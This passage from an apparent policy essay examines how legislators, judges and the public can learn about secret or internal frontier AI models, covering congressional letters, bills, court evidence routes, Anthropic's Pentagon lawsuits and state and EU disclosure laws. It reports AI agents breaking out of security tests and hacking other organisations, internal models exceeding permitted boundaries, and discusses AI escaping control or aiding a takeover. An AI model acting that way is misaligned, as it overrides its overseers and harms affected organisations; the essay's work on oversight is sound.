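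Republican senator Jim Banks came closest to the concerns of the 2025 proposals. His letter to the Treasury Secretary (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026) deals with models known only to a company's employees. Banks asked what information about these models mattered most for national security and public safety, and when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially. He requested a briefing for staff within 60 days.

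Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary on August 13 and set a September 1 deadline for a reply (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why CAISI's directors were removed, why documents about its testing agreements were taken down and why its reports were blocked. He also asked about Chinese propaganda and how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent head.

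None of these letters could compel an answer. Officials may have replied privately, but the public results were poor. The framework was still unpublished a week after the Gillibrand group's deadline, and in November the testing unit was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The requests were also modest. Most questions were about procedure, and nobody asked the executive to give Congress its test results for a particular American model.

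### What members asked the companies

The letters to developers were more specific because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had broken out of security tests and hacked into other organisations, including Hugging Face. On August 10 Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats asked OpenAI for the logs and for answers to more than 23 questions, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that a similar letter to Anthropic had 22 signatures. All 22 signers had also signed the OpenAI letter.

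OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, but neither released the logs. OpenAI referred Casar to its own presentation and blog post, and to reports by outside investigators. Casar (2026) objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access. He also complained that OpenAI had not told him how often models used internally had exceeded their permitted boundaries in the past year, or whom it had informed each time. Rep. Casar's office reports in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic did not answer a very similar question. That question was the most useful one in the letters for learning about models the public can't see. Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full.

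In its reply, OpenAI did not name any government agency that had received information about the incident. But a White House official had said that Kratsios was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. It isn't clear who briefed him or whether the briefing went beyond what OpenAI had published.

Casar's group had little leverage because its party was in the minority. He and 18 other Democrats also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold open hearings with the companies' chief executives, Common Dreams reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, could open an investigation of OpenAI himself, and did so in September. He complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its account of the hack, Axios reported.

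Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* anticipated that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would have more incentive to oversee him. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take over in January 2027, when they will be able to issue subpoenas, which Casar could not. An investigation with subpoenas could obtain much more than his letters did, but it would also depend on the result of the next election.

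### Briefings from the developers

Developers also volunteered information. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings on their new hacking models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefed several committees in both houses that week, and that Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

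On May 13 Anthropic gave the committee's members a live, closed-door demonstration of Mythos. The committee's top Democrat and both party leaders on its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, were among those who could not attend, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Ogles and Ramirez later jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the July hack (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

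These briefings gave members of both parties real information about capabilities, which is more than the executive order provides. However, the companies chose what to show, and the briefings covered models they had already announced. Briefings can also turn into lobbying. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders in the same week that his company published its plan for a federal AI law. A chief executive who was planning to seize power would also be very unlikely to brief legislators about it.

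### Making disclosure a duty

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced systems to give the programme detailed information before deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that supports the bill, lists training data, weights and architecture among the required information. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency.

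MIRI points out that the bill does not require disclosure before training or internal use, so a company could keep its strongest model for itself and never report it. The bill also sends the technical information to a department that answers to the president, while Congress gets recommendations. To guard against a power grab by either a company or a president, the bill would need to cover internal models and send the findings directly to committees with members from both parties.

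The bill had not become law a year after its introduction. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Hawley welcomed the president's voluntary reviews but urged Congress to make them mandatory by passing the bill. Blumenthal was still describing what the bill "would" require when he sent OpenAI a list of questions on September 9 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Rozen reported in August that another bill, for mandatory independent security audits, had not moved forward either.

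A more ambitious plan would give Congress a vote on how the government itself uses AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems come to do the work of whole departments, the article argues, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of a department head. The plan would work in four steps:

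1. Congress lists sensitive uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and bans AI from them by default.
2. The executive develops and tests a system, which it may do without permission.
3. The president sends Congress a proposal with a technical description, the test results, the safeguards, and rules on who may use the system and for what.
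4. Congress negotiates changes and, if satisfied, passes an ordinary law that approves that system alone.

Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Simpler, narrow AI systems could be approved in advance.

The plan's great strength is that the executive would need something from Congress. A president could ignore Gillibrand's letter with little consequence, but if he withheld test results under this plan, he would not get to use the system. The plan would not cover a company's internal models, though, and its exemption for testing would let the executive possess a very powerful system before any vote. Another difficulty is that developers may replace a model within months, so the institute would let Congress specify in advance which changes need no new vote.

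The institute thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous, though it accepts that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and therefore a strange body to trust with detailed technical decisions. It also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. This precedent shows that Congress can legally exercise such control, but not that it could use it well today. Congress has not adopted the plan.

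A simple reporting duty would be easier to pass. In its policy ideas, Forethought notes that Congress must pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and that members can add provisions to these more easily than they can pass a separate law. It proposes using these bills to require logs of government AI use, let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and have systems automatically report suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies. Congress could also add a requirement to keep a committee fully and currently informed about tests of frontier models.

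### Technical staff

A committee that receives test results needs people who can interpret them. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this kind of work, but stopped funding it in 1995. Since then, the gap in expertise between Congress and AI companies has grown. After the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards disabled, Representative Andy Ogles told reporters that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios. Demonstrations get members' attention, but a member who watches a model succeed once can't tell how often it fails or whether cheaper models can do the same.

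The Institute for Law & AI proposes a new Congressional AI Research Office. It would have secure computers, staff with security clearances, and the expertise to run its own tests and question other people's. Some staff would serve all members, while the rest would work for either the majority or the minority. Each party would then have advisers it trusted, though they might interpret the same result in opposite ways. That risk seems acceptable, because a president's allies could not suppress a warning simply by controlling the office. Forethought also suggests cheaper steps, such as fellowships that place technical experts in Congress and more auditors for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

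### Leaks and partisan use

The usual objection to informing more legislators is that they will leak. In a Statecraft interview, Edmondson said people in Congress had told her that Congress could not keep a secret like the atomic bomb today, because somebody would want the attention. She is less sure, since senior members of the security committees tend to be discreet. In her experience, members often talk when they feel a briefing has told them too little. After a briefing on the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Senator Mike Lee went straight to the television cameras to describe the questions he had asked and the answers he got.

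A small audience doesn't guarantee secrecy either, as Rayburn's encounter with the reporter shows. In June 2026 Warner told an open hearing, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The public could not tell which account was more accurate. A short written summary for the whole committee would have made a misunderstanding less likely, without having to identify any of the flaws.

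Legislators will also use capability information against their opponents. Edmondson observes that a video of a member berating an official is now a good way to raise money. The 2026 letters were partly partisan too, since only Democrats signed the Gillibrand and Casar letters. But three Republicans, Budd, Banks and Hawley, raised similar concerns. Partisan motives can also be useful, because the president's opponents have the most reason to look for abuses that his allies would prefer to ignore.

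Suppressing information can be as partisan as leaking it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament and more than one party, who can see secret material. The prime minister nominates them and can remove sensitive passages from their reports. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in British politics. He cleared it only after winning the December election, and it could not be published until a new committee had formed. In July 2020 the opposition members and one Conservative, Julian Lewis, elected Lewis chairman over Johnson's preferred candidate, and the committee published the report within days. A law on AI disclosure could prevent a similar delay by setting a deadline for clearance and giving the oversight committee the final decision on publication.

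## Informing courts

A developer can brief a congressional committee whenever the members agree to listen, but it can't brief a federal judge this way. Federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions because the Constitution limits them to actual disputes. In 1793 George Washington's government sent the Supreme Court 29 questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France, and the justices declined to answer them. Judges also may not discuss a pending case with only one side. A judge who had received private briefings from OpenAI about its models might have to withdraw from a later case about those models.

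Developers can contribute to general AI training for judges, such as the Federal Judicial Center's courses. But judges normally learn facts about a particular unreleased model only through a lawsuit, a prosecution, or a government request for a warrant or surveillance order. Someone outside the court has to bring the case or make the request, and that person needs a reason to think the model matters.

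### What the proposals ask of courts

Forethought does not specify which court would help oversee a centralised AI project or how that court would get information, and its report's call for more technical expertise in government leaves out the judiciary. Yet one of its scenarios depends on judges yielding to pressure from a popular president and letting him replace officials throughout the executive with AI systems that put his directives first. Better-informed judges might at least have asked what the systems would do with an illegal order, though information would not have protected them from the pressure.

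Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, later suggested giving the judiciary access to frontier AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she predicted that information would soon multiply so fast that nobody could keep up without AI to filter it, and wondered how the Supreme Court would analyse information in 10 or 20 years. This is a good argument for giving judges better tools, but access to frontier AI would do little to inform them about secret systems, because a model searching a case file can't tell a judge about a system the file never mentions.

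Hadshar's suggestion also doesn't specify who would supply the AI. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive branch's purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer a government version of Claude to all three branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Six months later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Courts that get their AI through the executive branch could lose it just as quickly.

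### How secret evidence reaches a judge

| Route | Who starts it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery under a protective order | A party to a lawsuit | Objections to relevance or cost; limits on evidence in challenges to agency decisions; the state secrets privilege |
| Private inspection by the judge | A party, or the judge | The judge's own reluctance; a government claim that even the judge should not look |
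| Classified Information Procedures Act | Prosecutors or the defendant in a criminal case | Prosecutors can offer a summary or drop the charge |
| Surveillance court | Almost always the government | The government doesn't apply; the judges don't appoint an outside adviser |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, often at a party's request | No evidence to examine; no security clearance |

In discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions. Judges routinely protect trade secrets with protective orders, which limit who may see the material, often to the lawyers and their experts. Discovery could therefore work well for obtaining a developer's internal test results. It works less well against the government, because a judge reviewing an agency's decision usually considers only the record that the agency itself has compiled. Anyone challenging the decision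 needs strong signs of bad faith to get more.

A judge can also read a document privately, without showing it to the other side. This is a reasonable way to check whether a memo matches the government's description of it. But a judge reading a classified system card alone would have nobody to point out that the most important test was missing. A court-appointed expert could help, and both sides could normally question the expert about the findings. To see classified material, the expert would need a clearance from the executive, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them.

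Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 because some defendants were threatening to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges. A defendant must now announce in advance which classified information he wants to use. The judge decides in a closed hearing whether to allow it, and prosecutors can propose an unclassified summary instead. If the summary is inadequate and the government still refuses to release the information, the judge can dismiss the charges. The threat of dismissal gives the court leverage because the government wants a conviction. The Act doesn't apply to civil suits, where the government usually welcomes dismissal.

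The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have had to appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find this inappropriate, and they can also appoint technical advisers. Before the government asks to use a new surveillance technique, the court's rules require it to explain in writing what the technique is and how it will probably use it. This is the closest the federal courts have to the early warning recommended in the 2025 proposals, but it covers only surveillance that needs the court's approval, so the government would not have to tell the court about a model that planned an election campaign or designed weapons.

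Police who apply for an ordinary warrant face no general rule of this kind. In 2014, judges in the county around Tacoma, Washington, discovered that they had for years been authorising the police to use a device that imitates a mobile phone mast and collects data from every phone nearby. The applications had not described the device. Once the judges knew about it, they required officers to disclose any plan to use it.

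### The state secrets privilege

The government can block most of these routes in a civil case by claiming the state secrets privilege, which only it can claim. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the judge must exclude the evidence, however badly the other side needs it. Sometimes the judge has to dismiss the whole case, for instance because the government could not defend itself without revealing the secret.

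The Supreme Court set out this procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. Three widows had sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Court upheld the refusal without any judge reading the report. The families obtained it about half a century later and found that it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment, but judges still refused to reopen the case. The case shows the danger of trusting an official's description of a document. The danger is greater with AI because the description may be all that a judge can understand.

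The government can claim the state secrets privilege even when the defendant is a company. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, by five men who said the company had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government had joined the case to claim the privilege, and it could do the same if someone sued an AI developer over a secret project for the government.

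### A hypothetical case

Suppose a president's aides use an undisclosed AI system to decide which organisations to weaken before an election. The system recommends cancelling the federal grant of a charity that registers voters, finds a minor accounting error to use as a pretext, and drafts a dull memo for an official to sign. The charity's director suspects political revenge and sues.

She has lost money because of the decision, so she has the concrete injury that a federal court requires. If the aides had used the system only to watch her, she might not have met this requirement, because she could not have shown that anyone was watching.

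Next, she has to write a complaint with enough facts to make her claim plausible. Nobody outside the executive knows the system exists, so she can't say that it chose her charity, or that it chose 40 others for the same reason. An allegation that a secret AI is running a campaign against the president's opponents would look like a fantasy. She can still allege ordinary political retaliation, but the cancelled grant comes with an apparently sensible reason, and judges presume officials act properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The judge will probably dismiss the case at this stage.

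Even if she gets past this step, the agency will produce the memo as its record of the decision. She has no grounds to ask for the system's logs, and a general demand for all documents about AI would look like a fishing expedition. Since nobody has asked for the secret, the government doesn't need to claim privilege, so the judge has no reason to inspect anything privately or appoint an expert.

Now suppose a published report had revealed a year earlier that the White House was using a model with exceptional skill at political strategy. The director could ask specifically whether anyone had used it on her case, and ask the judge to order the government to preserve the logs. She would still be far from winning, because knowing what a model can do doesn't prove anyone used it against her. The records of its use would therefore matter more to her than the test scores. The government might also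 claim the state secrets privilege at this stage, but the judge would at least have to rule on the claim, and the public would know the government had made it.

Two surveillance cases suggest how much this knowledge can matter. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the NSA was intercepting their foreign communications, because they couldn't show that it was doing so or soon would. Four months later the press published a secret order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued, and in 2015 an appeals court held that it was entitled to sue and that the programme was illegal. The cases also differed in the programmes they concerned, but without the leak the ACLU could only have suspected,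 as the earlier group did, that it was being monitored.

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

In 2026 two courts had to weigh the executive branch's security claims about an AI developer. Anthropic and the Department of War were in dispute because the company refused to permit the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, just over an hour after Trump's order to the agencies, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of certain government contracts. The department used two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on March 9.

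Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's entire rationale was set out in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives declared in writing that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what the department asks it. The department also tests each new model before using it. The government produced no evidence against this and gave up Michael's claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged model in future, and that the government no longer trusted the company.

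Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security. But she found no fact linking its fear of sabotage to Anthropic's conduct, so even "maximum deference" could not save the designation. She also compared the government's stated fear with its behaviour. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its technology because it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael told the company that the two sides were very close to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

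Lin's ruling also enforced a duty to inform Congress. The statute required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that left this out, and Lin counted the omission among the reasons the designation was unlawful. Congress had not asked for the missing explanation. A reporting duty can therefore have some force even when legislators are passive, as long as the decision injures someone who can sue.

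Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

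The federal appeals court in Washington took a view much closer to Thayer's. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

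In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin had treated what appear to be some of the same events as minor. In her account, a health agency got refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised a question about the military operation, but its chief executive then confirmed that the company had no objection.

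The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. The courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin thought the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The Washington majority thought the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

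The lawsuits made a good deal of information public. The government publicly filed its whole record in the California case, including months of private emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive. Its lawyers also had to say what Hegseth's order meant. He had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but they said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

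Anthropic had advantages that the charity's director lacked: the president had announced the measures on social media, the company could afford to fight in two courts at once, and it understood the technology better than the officials did. It still had to sue to learn the factual basis for the designation. Under the statute in the Washington case, a party can seek review only if the government has notified it, and must do so within 60 days. The government can delay that notice when it sees an urgent security need. If judges defer this much on a commercial product whose maker is in court to explain it, they will probably defer more on a secret system that the plaintiff has never seen.

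Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the ruling, it will bind later panels of the only court that can hear challenges under that statute.

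## Informing the public

If there had been a public report on the secret system in the hypothetical case, the charity director's lawyers would have given it to the judge without a private briefing, and every member of Congress could have read it the same day.

Public disclosure also lets people act without permission. A senator in the minority can't call a hearing alone, but a journalist who reads a system card can phone the company's former staff that afternoon. Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its loss record, METR had analysed the figures and Anthropic had published its own loss record. Probably neither would have happened if OpenAI had only briefed a committee in private.

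Publication is also hard to reverse. In June 2026, officials could stop CAISI from issuing new reports but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. When documents about CAISI's testing agreements disappeared from the web, Khanna could ask why, because they had once been public.

Publication is a useful addition to briefing officials but a poor substitute for it, because no particular person has to respond to a published document. Voters can blame a committee chairman who ignored a briefing, but a warning deep inside a system card may go unnoticed. Companies also leave many details out of public documents that an official could safely see.

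### California's SB 53

By August 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers, but only California's was in force. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024 after vetoing a stricter bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust. These are reasons to regulate any risky product, and the law is mainly about accidents and misuse.

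The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, or a system card containing the same information, that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

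A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it offered the model to selected partners for security work. Use by staff alone is not deployment, however long it lasts, so the law would not have required a transparency report on Model 2.

California requires AI companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), late amendments to the bill removed a requirement to make the assessments public, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum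 penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Three business associations still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that the office would have to guard them against criminals and foreign adversaries.

The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The law lets the office or the attorney general pass reports of serious incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't extend this permission to the summaries. An official who found a summary alarming would have no clear authority to show it to a legislator.

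From 2027, California's legislature will receive annual reports with anonymised totals of the incidents and the employee reports. The law also requires companies to report on their internal models, but it does not give the legislature these internal-use summaries, and the annual incident report need not mention them.

Even the office may learn little about a possible coup. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The last category would not cover a model that hacked the army's computers under a chief executive's close supervision. A takeover without bloodshed might not meet the definition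 either.

Two further limits weaken the law:

- It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A president who wanted to keep a joint project from California could try to write secrecy into the contract.
- The threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude very capable models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. If the company's figures count training as the statute does, the law did not require transparency reports on those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway.

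California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The penalty is also small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the main duties apply, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed an amendment finalizing the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies much of California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the differences between the two laws lead to more disclosure in New York.

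Companies must send their internal-use summaries to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services at least quarterly, unless the office agrees to less frequent reports. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028 it must also send a yearly report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members from both parties on two committees. The report will contain anonymised information about incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier safety.

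That list of recipients is the closest any of these laws comes to Forethought's wish to inform several legislators from every major party. The office decides what they receive, and it could include a useful account of internal models or leave them out. The office can also make rules and may consider further publication requirements, so New York could require more publication without passing another law.

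New York also requires developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which could help officials see who might control a powerful model. A listed company must name only those with a stake of at least 50%, and it may have no owner that large.

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

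The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, requires a company to publish a redacted copy of its auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with several duties, including the duty to report on internal use. The public could therefore learn whether a company had sent its confidential summaries about internal use, but not what they contained. Those summaries go to the state's emergency management agency and, as in California, aren't on the list of documents that officials may forward to legislators.

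### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For their most capable models, companies that sign write a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and send both to the AI Office in the European Commission, the EU's executive.

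Under the Code, the public gets much less information than officials do. Companies publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. Compared with California law, the Code gives officials more information but gives citizens a weaker right to read it.

The Code also treats internal use differently. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. They point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what a company should disclose or make public about internal deployment. A company normally has to submit the model report when it puts the model on the European market. The preamble to the Act generally exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for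 others, so a company could probably avoid reporting its strongest model to the AI Office by never selling it.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; report on each deployed model | Framework; report on each deployed model | Framework; report on each deployed model; redacted audit | Summaries, where necessary |
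| Who learns about internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, on a need-to-know basis, the attorney general's staff | AI Office, through reports on marketed models |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
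| Regular report to legislators | Anonymised incidents and employee reports, from 2027 | Anonymised incidents and other relevant information, from 2028 | Anonymised incidents and other relevant information, from 2029 | None under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

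The European fine is the only one large enough to worry a leading developer. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin imposing it on August 2, 2026.

### How many branches these laws inform

Every confidential report on internal use goes to an executive body. The state legislatures receive summaries of incidents, and courts receive nothing regularly. These laws divide information between branches little better than the federal order does, when measured against Forethought's proposal.

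They do divide it between governments, which matters if the president is the danger. California's emergency office answers to the governor, and voters elect the attorneys general of all three states separately from their governors. A president can move CAISI's staff to the White House, but he couldn't give orders to a state official who learned that a company was giving one person sole use of a very powerful model. However, the laws don't require companies to report this.

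Courts may benefit later, because all three states require companies to keep the unredacted versions of their public documents for at least five years. Someone who sued in 2029 over a model deployed in 2027 could ask for those versions. Under the state laws, citizens can't sue over missing disclosures, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties.

States may not have been able to pass much more. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states had enacted the modest bills that followed existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones had failed. Writing existing practice into law still has some value. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because companies with increasingly powerful models might otherwise cut back their disclosures to compete.

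### Two company plans for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for Congress. OpenAI's blueprint, released on June 2, would make the provisions shared by the three state laws national. Companies would publish frameworks and transparency reports with redactions, and independent auditors would check their compliance each year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, restoring some of the information the public lost when CAISI stopped reporting.

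CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that most of what the plan needs does not yet exist and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

OpenAI wants certified outside assessors to periodically examine highly capable internal models, the company's monitoring, and its progress towards AI that improves itself. The assessors would give their findings to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers. Congress would therefore learn about internal models from CAISI, which has moved much closer to the president since the plan was written.

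Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, is stricter. It recommends that companies publish test summaries, frameworks and system cards, and regularly report to the public on their overall risk. Companies would have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The government could block or delay a dangerous deployment, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue, Quartz reported. The plan's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, so it would probably cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 may miss.

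Anthropic previously backed laws that required only transparency. In his essay accompanying the plan, Amodei writes that the company wanted evidence about the risks before asking for targeted rules, and that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

The plans differ most on state law. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. Anthropic would have Congress override them only if it passed something at least as strict, and only for functions that it expressly took over. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes "closely related reporting obligations" among the functions that Congress might take over. Either plan could therefore end the confidential reports to the states, leaving a federal agency as the only official recipient. That would be a real loss for anyone worried about a president, unless Congress received the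 reports too.

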